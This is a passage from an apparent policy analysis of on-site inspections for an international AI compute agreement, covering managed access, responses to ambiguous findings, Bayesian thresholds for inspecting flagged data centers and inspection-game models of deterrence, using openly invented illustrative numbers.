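A state can remove the chips much faster. At eight chips per server, 10,000 H100s fill 1,250 servers, which 50 workers removing two servers an hour each could clear in under 13 hours. These working speeds are invented, but they suggest that the 24-hour access rule in MIRI's draft treaty could give a well-prepared state enough time to remove the chips.

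Data can disappear even faster. If B has encrypted its logs, it can make them unreadable in seconds by destroying the key. It can also copy a trained model onto a few storage drives and carry them out in a bag. Missing logs would not prove that B had something to hide. Baker and colleagues note that some AI companies let customers choose to have none of their data stored, and they suggest that verification data could be kept for only a few days to protect privacy.

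Speed of access matters most for counting the chips. No realistic notice period is short enough for inspectors to find out what the chips computed, so an agreement would have to require operators to keep records in advance. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data would add around 0.01% or less to the cost of running a model. The obstacle is secrecy rather than cost. A record-keeping rule would at least make missing logs a violation at declared sites, but it would add little against a state that hides a whole data center, since hiding it already breaks a larger rule.

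Inspectors can preserve the evidence by watching the exits if they reach the gate before B can clear the building. The Chemical Weapons Convention has rules for monitoring vehicles that leave a challenged site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe a more demanding precedent, in which thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Servers are easier to hide in a vehicle than missiles, so inspectors monitoring a data center would also have to look inside ordinary delivery vans.

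### Managed access and what it costs

Managed access is easiest when the evidence A needs is separate from the information B wants to protect. For example, B may not mind if A learns how many H100s it owns, as long as A learns nothing about the models running on them. Inspecting past computing is harder because A would need to examine the same code, data and models that B wants to keep secret. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff.

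The table shows how some restrictions could work in a data center:

| Restriction | What it protects | What inspectors lose | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escorts accompany the inspectors everywhere | Equipment, from theft or sabotage | Frank conversations with staff | Private interviews elsewhere |
| Staff cover screens and lock away documents | Models, code and customer data | Most evidence of what the chips computed | Automated tests with a limited output |
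| Only site staff may open servers | Equipment and hardware designs | A close examination of the chips | Inspectors choose the servers and watch |
| Some rooms stay closed | Military or intelligence work | A complete chip count | Measurements of the power and cooling that reach the room |
| Inspectors bring no electronics | Anything a hidden device could record | Independent photographs, attestation and measurements | Devices that both sides have examined |

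Some of these restrictions hardly hinder inspectors. Escorts are normal in nuclear arms control, according to Baker and colleagues, and they do not stop inspectors from counting. Keeping a room closed may also be harmless if its power supply is small enough. A 300 kW supply could run around 300 H100s, so inspectors checking a limit of 1,000 would not need to go in. If the supply were 3 MW, they could no longer rule out a violation from outside.

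Automated tests could recover some information about what the chips computed. Baker and colleagues suggest running such tests on a small computing cluster that the verifier supplies and operates, while the inspected state guards the room and controls what leaves it. The strictest test would output only whether the state complied. A few more kilobytes of output might help explain a strange result but could also leak an algorithm or some training data. Copying a large model might take terabytes, so the two sides could agree on a limit that allows more than one bit of output but is still too small to copy the model.

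B might offer a video tour instead of a visit. Avellar and Grunewald describe tours in which site staff carry the camera while the inspector gives unpredictable instructions, such as to open a certain rack or hold up a code. They rate these tours as less effective than physical inspections because a company could stage the scene or fake the video feed with AI. A state with much greater resources could presumably do this better, so video seems better suited to following up a visit than replacing one.

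Companies may resist even carefully limited inspections. The US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The paper proposes limiting data center inspections to the largest clusters. That would spare most companies, but a state that wanted to cheat could spread its chips over several smaller sites. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would reduce what inspectors might see by accident.

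### What to do with an ambiguous finding

Suppose the inspectors find 500 AI chips, which is within the limit, and a locked room that draws 3 MW. B says the room holds classified military servers. Baker and colleagues list five increasingly forceful responses to such a finding.

- A could ask for clarification, as it could before the visit. Studies of arms control recommend a permanent commission of experts for this purpose, so that the two sides can discuss a strange reading before it becomes a public accusation.
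- A could begin a focused investigation, using the normal methods more intensively on this building and the people who work there. When the IAEA cannot resolve a discrepancy, it may similarly recount all the nuclear material at a facility. The expense gives B a reason to keep better records in the future.
- With B's consent, the inspectors could use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. They could get more detailed test results, then let more of B's employees check its declarations, and eventually read the code themselves.
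- In an extreme case, A could demand a precautionary pause, in which B switches off some or all of its AI computing while the investigation continues.
- The parties could impose part of a penalty, or impose the full penalty with some probability, without waiting for proof.

Clarification and focused investigation impose relatively little burden and could clear an innocent state. A state has the most reason to refuse more intrusive methods when it is guilty, so a rule that penalizes refusing entry would also have to penalize refusing those methods.

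Inspectors can verify a pause more easily than what the chips compute, because they can check that the chips have no power. MIRI's draft treaty relies on this, and not only in emergencies. If its verification body cannot get enough assurance about how chips are used, their owner must turn them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must keep confirming that they are off. But a pause at known sites does not stop chips that A has not found. It could also cost an innocent company a great deal of money, and a rival might demand a pause for that reason alone.

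Partial penalties address a different problem, which is that B can commit many small, ambiguous violations if A acts only on proof. Suppose B gains 10 from each violation and loses 50 from the full penalty. If B expects the penalty in one ambiguous case out of four, it loses 12.5 on average per violation, which is more than it gains. However, an innocent state with an unusual building would face the same risk. That is hard to justify unless the state could have avoided the ambiguity, for instance by keeping the records the agreement requires.

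### Who would carry out the inspections?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the annual pay of IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000. Senior machine learning engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would therefore struggle to hire and keep the people best able to recognize a disguised training run. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, already loses expertise because it limits its staff to seven years of service.

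The pay gap would be less of a problem at an undeclared facility. Counting chips and tracing cables takes data center technicians and electrical engineers, who do not earn millions. Inspectors would need the most expensive experts mainly to judge what the chips computed. Even so, technicians would need regular retraining. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast the chemical inspection procedures of 1997, which still largely work, with AI capabilities that change every 6 to 24 months.

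Governments could also get around the pay gap by sending their own experts. In a database of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. A US-China agreement could do the same, drawing on national laboratories and intelligence agencies. But B would then have more reason to worry about spying, and third countries might not believe what A's inspectors reported.

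### Has anyone tried it?

No government or research group appears to have published an account of a trial inspection of a data center for an AI agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes such trials, and Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs and for experts to try to defeat the proposed methods.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as "currently deployable". It also cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level includes short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework's creators consider that level not yet feasible. The two judgments are compatible because inspectors could visit and count chips now but could not yet be confident of catching a state that was actively deceiving them.

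The closest real examples come from export controls. According to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, the US Commerce Department began investigating the Singapore-based company Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring systems detected signs of possible chip diversion. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, US agents and Singaporean officials carried out an on-site check and interviewed a Megaspeed executive.

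The Megaspeed check was close to a two-stage inspection, since remote signs and records led to a visit. But Singapore's authorities took part, whereas a state hiding its own data center would try to obstruct the inspectors. The public also cannot judge how well the visit worked. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes the account the Commerce and Justice departments gave in November 2026, about 17 months after the check, but includes no chip count or other physical finding from the visit. The departments announced no charges against the company in that account.

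## How suspicious must a site look before inspectors are sent?

Inspectors cannot search every building with a row of large fans on its roof, so a state needs a rule for deciding which flagged sites to inspect. The decision should depend on how strong the warning signs are, how rare violations are, how much a visit costs and how much damage a wrong accusation would do.

The example below shows how these fit together. Its numbers are invented because nobody appears to have published error rates for finding and inspecting hidden data centers.

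### Two violations among 2,000 sites

Suppose a country has 2,000 candidate sites, two of which are undeclared AI facilities (a base rate of 0.1%). Another state flags 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. On average, it will flag 1.6 of the two violations and 99.9 of the 1,998 innocent sites, for a total of 101.5. A flagged site therefore has about a 1.6% chance (1.6/101.5) of being a violation.

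This figure is easy to confuse with the 80%, which is the chance that a violation will be flagged. A flagged site is still very unlikely to be a violation, because there are so many more innocent sites that can be flagged by mistake.

Now suppose that inspectors visit every flagged site. They recognize 90% of the violations they visit and wrongly accuse 1% of the innocent sites. If an adverse finding is a report that a site is a violation, the expected numbers are:

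| Group of sites | Violations | Innocent sites | Chance that a site in the group is a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 2 | 1,998 | 0.10% |
| Not flagged | 0.4 | 1,898.1 | 0.02% |
| Flagged | 1.6 | 99.9 | 1.6% |
| Flagged, then a clean finding | 0.16 | 98.9 | 0.16% |
| Flagged, then an adverse finding | 1.44 | 1.0 | 59% |

Even after an adverse finding, there is a 41% chance that the site is innocent. A clean finding lowers the probability of guilt to 0.16%, which is still higher than the 0.1% for an average site because the flag remains evidence and the inspectors may have missed something.

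These results follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It is simplest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a site is a violation divided by the probability that it is innocent. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. For a flag, the ratio is 0.80/0.05 = 16, and for an adverse finding it is 0.90/0.01 = 90. The odds after both are

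$$\frac{2}{1998}\times 16\times 90\approx 1.44,$$

or 59%. A clean finding has a ratio of 0.10/0.99, about 0.1, so it cancels most of the flag's effect but not all of it.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if inspectors make mistakes as rarely at flagged sites as at other sites, which is doubtful. The innocent sites that get flagged are the ones that look most like AI data centers, and some are data centers full of unusual chips. Inspectors could easily rule out a cold store once inside, but most cold stores would not be flagged. If inspectors wrongly accused 5% of the innocent flagged sites instead of 1%, the chance of a violation after an adverse finding would be only 22%.

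### What the inspectors cannot recover

The inspections reduce the expected number of innocent sites under accusation from 99.9 to 1. They can't find the 0.4 violations that the flags missed, because nobody visits those sites, and inspectors fail to recognize another 0.16 at the sites they do visit. Together the two stages catch 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of violations, compared with 80% for the flags alone.

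Perfect inspectors would only raise this to 80%. Flags that caught 90% of violations would raise it to 81% with the original inspectors. To detect more violations than its flags catch, a state would have to send inspectors to some unflagged sites, for example by choosing them at random.

Whether a 72% chance of catching each facility is good enough depends on what the state needs. If the chance of catching one facility is independent of the chance of catching the other, the state has a 92% chance of catching at least one and a 52% chance of catching both. Catching one may be enough if it leads investigators to the rest of a secret program. If a single undetected facility could do most of the harm, the 48% chance of missing at least one matters more.

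### When is a visit worth its cost?

Let p be the probability, before the visit, that a site is a violation. The inspection has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f. It costs C. Catching a violation averts harm worth B, and a false accusation costs F. (B is a quantity here, not a state.)

The state pays C whatever the inspectors find. With probability pd they catch a violation, which is worth B. With probability (1 − p)f they accuse an innocent site, which costs F. The visit is worth making if

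$$pdB-(1-p)fF-C>0.$$

Collecting the terms that contain p gives the inspection threshold:

$$p>\frac{C+fF}{dB+fF}$$

With C = 1, B = 200, d = 0.9, f = 0.01 and F = 50, the threshold is 1.5/180.5, or 0.83%. The units are arbitrary because only the ratios between C, B and F matter. A flagged site with a 1.6% probability of a violation qualifies for inspection, even though the odds are more than 60 to 1 that it is innocent, because catching a violation is worth 200 times the cost of a visit. If a visit costs 5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 3.0% and the same site no longer qualifies.

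The rule can also be written in terms of how strong the evidence must be. If π is the base rate, the signs at a site need a combined likelihood ratio of more than

$$\frac{C+fF}{dB-C}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

The required ratio is 8.4 when a visit costs 1 and 31 when it costs 5. The flags have a ratio of 16, which is enough in the first case but not in the second. This version is useful in a dispute because it separates the quality of the evidence from everything else. Two governments could agree that the flags have a ratio of 16 and still disagree about whether that is enough.

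The reasoning comes from medicine, where doctors must decide whether a patient is likely enough to be ill to justify a risky test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of illness. Below the lower "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Between the two, the doctor should test and act on the result. Above the upper "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing.

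Suspicion also has an upper threshold, above which a state would do better to accuse its rival immediately than to inspect first. With the original numbers, this threshold is about 70%. That figure assumes that an accusation based on satellite images and an informant would avert as much harm as one based on inspectors' count of the chips. Other governments would probably find the inspectors' count more convincing, so the real threshold is likely to be higher, and there may be none.

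The lower threshold also assumes that the state will act on an adverse finding. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, gives a standard rule for deciding whether to accuse. A government assigns a value to each of four outcomes: accusing a violator, accusing an innocent state, failing to accuse a violator, and not accusing an innocent state. It should accuse if accusing has a higher expected value than staying silent. If accusing a violator is worth 200 more than silence, and accusing an innocent state is 50 worse, the government should accuse when the probability of a violation exceeds 50/250, or 20%. In the example, the probability after a flag alone is 1.6%, which is enough to justify a visit but far below the threshold for an accusation. An adverse finding raises it to 59%, which is enough to accuse.

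The threshold also depends on how quickly inspectors get in. If the inspected state has time to truck its chips away, an inspection is less likely to succeed, so d falls. With the other numbers unchanged, a flagged site is no longer worth visiting once d drops below about 47%. Slow access therefore also reduces the number of sites worth inspecting.

### Why states would disagree about the costs

The formula looks precise, but governments would have to supply B, C and F themselves, and moderate changes can reverse the answer:

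| Change to the original values | Inspection threshold | Likelihood ratio needed | Are flags with a ratio of 16 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83% | 8.4 | Yes |
| A visit costs 5 instead of 1 | 3.0% | 31 | No |
| A false accusation costs 500 instead of 50 | 3.2% | 33 | No |
| Catching a violation averts 2,000 instead of 200 | 0.08% | 0.8 | Yes |
| Catching a violation averts 20 instead of 200 | 8.1% | 88 | No |

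B is the harm that a discovery would prevent, which may be much less than the harm a hidden AI facility could do. If the facility has already trained a dangerous model and copied it elsewhere, finding the chips may prevent very little. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes a similar point about an agreement meant to warn states of large training runs. Discovering a run after someone has copied the model gives states information but comes too late to warn them. B also depends on what the other parties would do about a violation. If they would only protest, B is small however dangerous the facility is.

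A government that expects advanced AI to threaten its survival will choose a very large B. With B at 2,000, the likelihood ratio needed is below 1, so an average site would qualify for inspection before any evidence about it was collected. Another government might think that AI poses modest risks and that its rival's hidden chips will mostly run chatbots. It would refuse visits that the first government considers obviously necessary, even if both accepted the same evidence.

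C includes travel, salaries and equipment, but these may be the smallest part for a valuable data center, because the site may have to stop work and its owner may lose secrets. Daley describes what inspectors could learn while checking a declared training run, including how fast a country can mobilize its computing capacity, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security. He also warns that the inspected state must consider what its rival might infer from the same data years later with better tools.

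Most of these costs fall on the inspected state, while the requesting state decides whether the visit is worthwhile. The requesting state may even gain from some of the inspected state's losses. Suppose learning about the rival's AI industry is worth 2 to the requesting state. Its own C then falls from 1 to −1 and the threshold becomes negative, so the requesting state would want to inspect every site, even those nobody suspects. Managed access reduces this incentive by limiting what inspectors can learn. Reciprocity may also help, because a government that expects foreign inspectors in its own data centers has a reason to count both sides' costs.

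F covers only the harm from a wrong adverse finding. The embarrassment of demanding a visit to a site that turns out to be innocent belongs in C. A false accusation could lead to sanctions against an innocent country, make governments doubt the next accusation, or cause a party to leave the agreement. A party leaving could make F enormous. But the formula multiplies F by f, the inspectors' false-alarm rate, so better inspection procedures can offset a large F. If F is 500 instead of 50, reducing f from 1% to 0.1% returns the threshold to its original value.

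The formula also gives no value to a clean finding. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) lists three purposes of verification: reassuring each side that the other is complying, limiting damage by finding violations promptly, and deterring violations. The formula covers only the second. If each correct clean finding were worth 0.5 in reassurance, the threshold would fall from 0.83% to about 0.56%. But reassurance can do harm if inspectors miss a real violation and the requesting state then stops watching the site.

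Technical work will not settle all of these disagreements. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, argues that technical evidence limits the plausible answers but that governments decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. A government that opposes an agreement can also exploit the uncertainty by treating every imaginable way of hiding a site as proof that verification will fail.

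Still, the parties could agree on part of the calculation. Daley proposes joint tests of monitoring systems, with threat scenarios chosen in advance, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. Such tests could measure the detection and false-alarm rates, leaving the parties to bargain over B, C and F. The tests would have to be fairly large. Suppose flags wrongly mark 10 of 200 sites known to be innocent. The measured false-alarm rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4 to 9%. If the flags catch 80% of violations, their likelihood ratio could be anywhere from about 9 to 33. That whole range is above the 8.4 needed when a visit costs 1, but it doesn't settle the case where a visit costs 5.

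### How rare are violations?

The base rate is the hardest number to measure, because a state doesn't know how many hidden facilities its rival has. Yet small changes in it can alter the decision to inspect. If only one of the 2,000 sites were a violation, a flagged site would have a 0.79% chance of being one, just below the 0.83% threshold. With ten violations, the chance would be 7.4%, enough to justify an inspection at either assumed cost of a visit.

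The base rate also affects how a government should interpret the inspectors' report. Suppose a trusting government expects one violation per 10,000 candidate sites and a suspicious government expects one per 100. If both see the same flag and the same adverse finding, the trusting government should conclude that there is a 13% chance the site is in violation, while the suspicious one should conclude 94%. Under the accusation rule above, only the suspicious government should accuse.

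O'Neill uses this feature of Bayes' rule to explain how rational people could disagree about Soviet compliance with arms control treaties. Their prior beliefs may rest on real experience of another country's goals and politics. Under an AI agreement, then, even an inspection with a 1% false-alarm rate may not convince an ally of the accused.

Inspections are not worth having if violations are rare enough. Weissenberger modeled a state that does not know whether its treaty partner would always comply, always violate, or violate unless deterred. He derived conditions under which the state's best choice is not to verify, and found that it should verify less as an always-compliant partner becomes more likely. The trusting government in the example is in a similar position. It would stay silent even after an adverse finding, so the visit would offer it only reassurance.

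Lowering the limit on computing capacity would probably reduce the base rate by adding innocent candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 MW, many times the number above 10 MW. If the example had 20,000 candidate sites instead of 2,000, with the same two violations and error rates, there would be about 1,000 flags, each with a 0.16% chance of being right. A lower limit would presumably also turn up more violations, but their number would have to rise about fivefold for a flagged site to qualify for even the cheaper visit. Flags would also be weaker evidence at small sites.

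For a decision about one site, a state can use its average estimate of the base rate. If it thinks zero and four violations are equally likely, the average is two, and a flagged site again has a 1.6% chance of being a violation. But when the base rate is uncertain, the result of one inspection changes the probabilities for other sites. If inspectors confirm one violation, the state knows that there are three more, and the probability for every other flagged site rises to about 2.3%. A first discovery can therefore justify inspecting sites that did not warrant it before.

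### Twenty visits for a hundred flags

Even if all 101.5 flagged sites clear the threshold, the inspected state may not allow that many visits. If the agreement permits 20 a year and the requesting state picks flagged sites at random, it will visit an average of only 0.32 violations and recognize 0.28. Its chance of catching a given violation that year falls to 14%, from 72% if it could visit every flagged site. Visiting the whole list would take about five years.

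A limit of 20 visits would mainly reflect what governments would tolerate, since an agency could organize many more. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the IAEA carried out about 2,900 in-field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020.

The requesting state can catch many more violations by ranking the flagged sites. Suppose it checks customs records that link 50% of AI facilities, but only 5% of innocent sites, to a shipment of AI chips, and that these records are independent of the original flags. About 5.8 flagged sites will have such a link, and each has a 14% chance of being a violation. The other 95.7 have a 0.84% chance each, because the lack of a link is evidence of innocence. If inspectors visit the 5.8 first and use their remaining visits on the others, the chance of catching a given violation rises from 14% to 41%.

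Most of that comes from the first few visits. The remaining 14 add only about 5 percentage points, and those sites, at 0.84%, are barely above the threshold. The state should work down its ranked list until it reaches its limit on visits or a site below the threshold.

A limit also changes how sensitive the flags should be. O'Neill describes a verification system with an "identification curve", which plots correct accusations against false alarms as the user demands more or less evidence. (Engineers call it a receiver operating characteristic.) The same idea applies to flags, as in these invented settings:

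| Flag setting | Violations flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Expected flags | Violations caught if inspectors visit every flagged site | Violations caught with 20 random visits to flagged sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0.5% | 11 | 45% | 45% |
| Original | 80% | 5% | 101.5 | 72% | 14% |
| Loose | 95% | 20% | 401.5 | 86% | 4% |

Without a limit on visits, the loose flags catch the most violations. With 20 random visits they catch the fewest, because they also pick out 400 innocent sites. O'Neill criticizes rating verification by its detection rate alone, pointing out that a government could score 100% by declaring a violation on any evidence at all. In 1979 US Secretary of Defense Harold Brown described a scale on which US intelligence called verification "high confidence" if it would detect a violation 90 to 100% of the time, and the loose flags would earn that rating.

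The number of permitted visits can become a central dispute. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were needed because seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept rather than a technical calculation. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year still allowed underground tests.

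In the invented example, the choice between three and seven visits would matter if the sites were ranked by customs records. Three visits would give a 19% chance of catching a given violation, and seven would give 36%. If inspectors visited flagged sites at random, thechances would be 2% and 5%, so the choice would matter little. Better ranking might therefore be worth more to the requesting state than a few extra visits, and it would be less intrusive.

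Inspectors should rank sites by the expected net benefit of a visit rather than by probability alone, because violations differ in size. Suppose one site has a 2% chance of being a violation whose discovery would avert harm worth 400, and another has a 5% chance but would avert only 100. After subtracting the expected costs, a visit to the first is worth about 5.7 and a visit to the second about 3.0, so inspectors should visit the less suspicious site first.

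Asking for clarification first can shorten the list of sites to visit. Innocent owners have a reason to cooperate, since a few documents may spare them an inspection. If the inspected state could convincingly explain 80 of the 99.9 innocent sites and none of the violations, only 21.5 sites would remain on the list. Twenty visits would then catch 67% of violations, close to the 72% possible without a limit. This is the most attractive way to work within a small quota, but it depends on documents that a state with something to hide cannot easily forge.

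The requesting state must also decide when to use its visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a classic model by the mathematician Melvin Dresher, in which an inspector has fewer visits than time periods and the other side keeps count. If the inspector uses all 20 visits by March, the other side knows it is safe from inspection for the rest of the year. An early visit uses up money and goodwill and also leaves one fewer visit for later, so the requesting state should set a higher threshold when many months remain and few visits are left.

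### How close do published models come?

No published work on AI agreements appears to calculate a numerical inspection threshold from warning signs, though several proposals include some kind of trigger. Baker and colleagues propose a focused investigation after an ambiguous finding. In Daley's hypothetical US-China agreement, a joint technical body compares reports of chip use with chip inventories and requests managed access when the evidence suggests a violation. Neither proposal specifies how strong the evidence must be. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images as a "first filter" that needs corroboration, but leave the question of what should trigger a response to later research.

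Pauker and Kassirer's medical model is closest to the calculation in the example because it includes an imperfect test, the cost of testing and a decision that depends on the result. Arms control models often have more realistic opponents but only one stage. O'Neill treats all of a government's monitoring as a single test, after which the government makes an accusation or stays silent. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a model by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir that includes both false alarms and missed violations. The inspector in that model finds the best test for each false-alarm rate and then chooses the rate. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) credits Kilgour and Avenhaus with a 1994 model for dividing limited inspections among several parties, a problem similar to ranking.

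*Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (2015) models a guard who protects several targets and must decide where to go when a sensor roughly indicates which one is under attack. This has the same two steps as a flag followed by an inspection, but in the model, the alarm never sounds without an attack. Without false alarms, the example with 2,000 sites would lose 99.9 of its 101.5 flags, and the state would hardly need a threshold.

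The medical model is also limited because a government, unlike a disease, might change its behavior in response to a new threshold for inspection. O'Neill argues that the base rate depends on the quality of verification, because a state that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat.

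## What changes when the other side adapts to the trigger?

A state that hides a data center can change how the site looks to avoid the trigger, which is the sign or level of suspicion that leads to a visit. For example, if it learns that the trigger is a power draw above 10 MW, it can build several 9 MW sites instead. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, separate inspection problems from quality control because a factory inspector has no adversary who acts strategically.

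In the invented example with 2,000 sites, the flags marked 80% of violations and 5% of innocent sites. Suppose violators redesign their facilities until the flags mark only 10% of them. A flagged site then has about a 0.2% chance of being a violation, below the inspection threshold of 0.83%. A requesting state that followed the threshold strictly would stop inspecting. Violators could then stop disguising their facilities, the flags would work again, and inspections would resume. To escape this cycle, the requesting state has to consider how the prospect of a visit affects the decision to cheat, as well as what each visit is likely to find.

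### How much detection does deterrence take?

Suppose a violation gains a state b if nobody detects it and costs the state L if inspectors catch it, while compliance is worth zero. If P is the total probability that the flags and the inspectors together catch the violation, cheating has an expected value of (1 − P)b − PL. It doesn't pay if

$$P\ge\frac{b}{b+L}.$$

With b = 1 and L = 4, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. The original flags and inspectors would catch 72% of violations if inspectors visited every flagged site, so the requesting state could visit a random 28 of its roughly 100 flagged sites and still reach 20%.

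Once violators have adapted, visiting every flagged site catches only 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of violations. The requesting state can make up the difference with random visits to unflagged sites. If it visits a fraction r of them, it needs

$$0.9\,(0.1+0.9r)\ge 0.2,$$

which gives r of about 14%, or 258 visits. The table shows how the burden grows as the flags get worse:

| Violations that the flags mark | Visits to flagged sites | Random visits to unflagged sites | Total visits for a 20% detection probability |
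|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| 40% | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| 22% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 258 | 358 |
| 5% (no better than chance) | 100 | 344 | 444 |

None of the 258 random visits would meet the inspection threshold, since an unflagged site has only about a 0.09% chance of being a violation. Their value lies in deterrence. If they deter both violations, all 358 visits go to innocent sites, with a total downside of 537 in the example's units, including the risk of false accusations. That exceeds the 400 that catching both violations would have been worth. But deterrence also prevents the harm a facility would do before inspectors arrived. The visits would be worthwhile if each of the two violations would otherwise do more than about 268 in harm.

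Flags can help even when violators evade them, because several small sites need more staff and equipment than one large site, and training a model across them is harder. If hiding reduced the gain from cheating from 1 to 0.39, the 9% detection probability would be enough to deter it without any random visits.

The more a government expects to gain from secret AI development, the higher the chance of detection needed to deter it. If it expected a gain of 36 instead of 1, that chance would have to be 90%. Inspectors who recognize 90% of the violations at the sites they visit could achieve that only by visiting every site. A larger penalty would lower the chance needed, but governments may not be able to make such a threat credible to a rival.

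The timing of detection matters too. Avenhaus and Krieger quote the IAEA's aim of deterring violations "by the risk of early detection", and Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty built models in which an inspector gains by detecting a violation sooner. If a hidden facility could train a model in three months and copy it elsewhere, the 358 visits would have to take place every three months. A facility that had to run for three years would face a 9% risk each year, or about 25% over the three years if the risks were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since a disguise that keeps a facility from being flagged in the first year may well still work in the third.

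### What happens when the inspector moves first?

Inspection games are mathematical models of this contest between an inspector with limited resources and a party that may gain by breaking the rules. Early work dealt with nuclear testing. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) presents a model of limited visits, intended for cases such as seismic events under a test ban. Dresher also noted that the other side might make detection less likely by tampering with what the inspector samples.

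An inspector should be unpredictable, as a small case shows. Suppose the inspector has one visit for two months, and the other state gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if caught. If the state knows which month the inspector will visit, it cheats in the other. The formula in *Recursive Inspection Games* gives a one-third probability of visiting in the first month. Cheating in that month then gains the state 1/3 on average. Waiting gains it the same, because there is a one-third chance that the inspector has already used the visit and the state can cheat safely, and otherwise it complies and gains nothing.

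In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler showed that the inspector can do better by announcing such a random schedule and committing to it. The state then complies as long as the inspector has visits left. In the two-month case, it complies in the first month but still cheats in the second if the inspector has already used the visit. *Inspection Games*, a 1995 survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, calls this advantage leadership.

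Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, come closest to modeling a warning before an inspection. One state chooses whether to comply while the other chooses whether to inspect, and an inspection may miss a violation. If they choose at the same time, there are three possible equilibria (pairs of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone), and none guarantees compliance. If the inspector first announces a strategy and credibly commits to it, compliance becomes certain, provided inspections are likely enough to detect a violation. Both sides generally end up better off.

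The earlier numbers illustrate this result for a single site with no flags. If the two sides choose simultaneously, the inspector visits 22% of the time and the state cheats 0.83% of the time. The 22% chance of a visit leaves the state indifferent between cheating and complying, and the 0.83% chance of a violation leaves the inspector indifferent between visiting and not visiting. Each undetected violation is a loss of 200 to the inspector, so its expected loss is about 1.7. If the inspector instead commits to visiting slightly more than 22% of the time, the state does better by complying, and the inspector loses only about 0.33, on visits that find nothing.

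With a warning in this sense, the other state learns how likely a visit is, but not when or where it will happen. Advance notice of a particular visit would have nearly the opposite effect, since it would give the state time to remove the chips.

The commitment is also hard to keep. Weissenberger points out that an inspector who has secured compliance would be tempted to stop challenging the other side. A legislature could easily feel the same temptation after hundreds of visits over three years had found nothing. An agreement could reduce the temptation by fixing the number of random visits in advance and choosing the sites by a lottery that both sides can check.

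Weissenberger also finds that the successful design requiring the least inspection effort is barely strict enough to deter, so a small error can make deterrence fail completely. If the penalty were 3 instead of 4, the inspector would need a 25% detection probability and 375 random visits instead of 258. Some spare capacity would be sensible because nobody will know another government's b and L precisely.

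### Should the trigger be secret?

If a published trigger is set at 10 MW, a cheating state will aim for 9 MW. Publishing the trigger still has some clear advantages. Owners of cryptocurrency mines could register their sites and supply documents before anyone suspected them, and the inspected state could check whether a request followed the rules or was a pretext.

A secret trigger is harder to evade at first, but it becomes less secret with every visit because the inspected state sees which buildings attract inspectors. The state could also test the trigger by putting large cooling units on an empty warehouse and waiting to see whether inspectors came. Secrecy also makes it harder to persuade other governments that an inspection request is justified. If the requesting state shows them its evidence, it may reveal a source and lose the ability to detect the next violation.

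To be deterred, the other state has to believe that its total risk of detection is high enough, but it doesn't have to know which sign would give it away. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the kinds of evidence that can justify a visit, the number of random visits and the results of joint tests, while keeping exact cut-offs and intelligence sources secret. An independent body might still need to see the secret part, because otherwise the inspected state would have to trust its rival's word.

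Random visits make this compromise more robust. They don't depend on any sign that a state can hide, so they still work after the trigger leaks. A visit chosen by lottery also implies no accusation, and nobody is embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The drawback is the number of visits, which is 258 in the example, far more than the assumed 20 a year that a government might tolerate.

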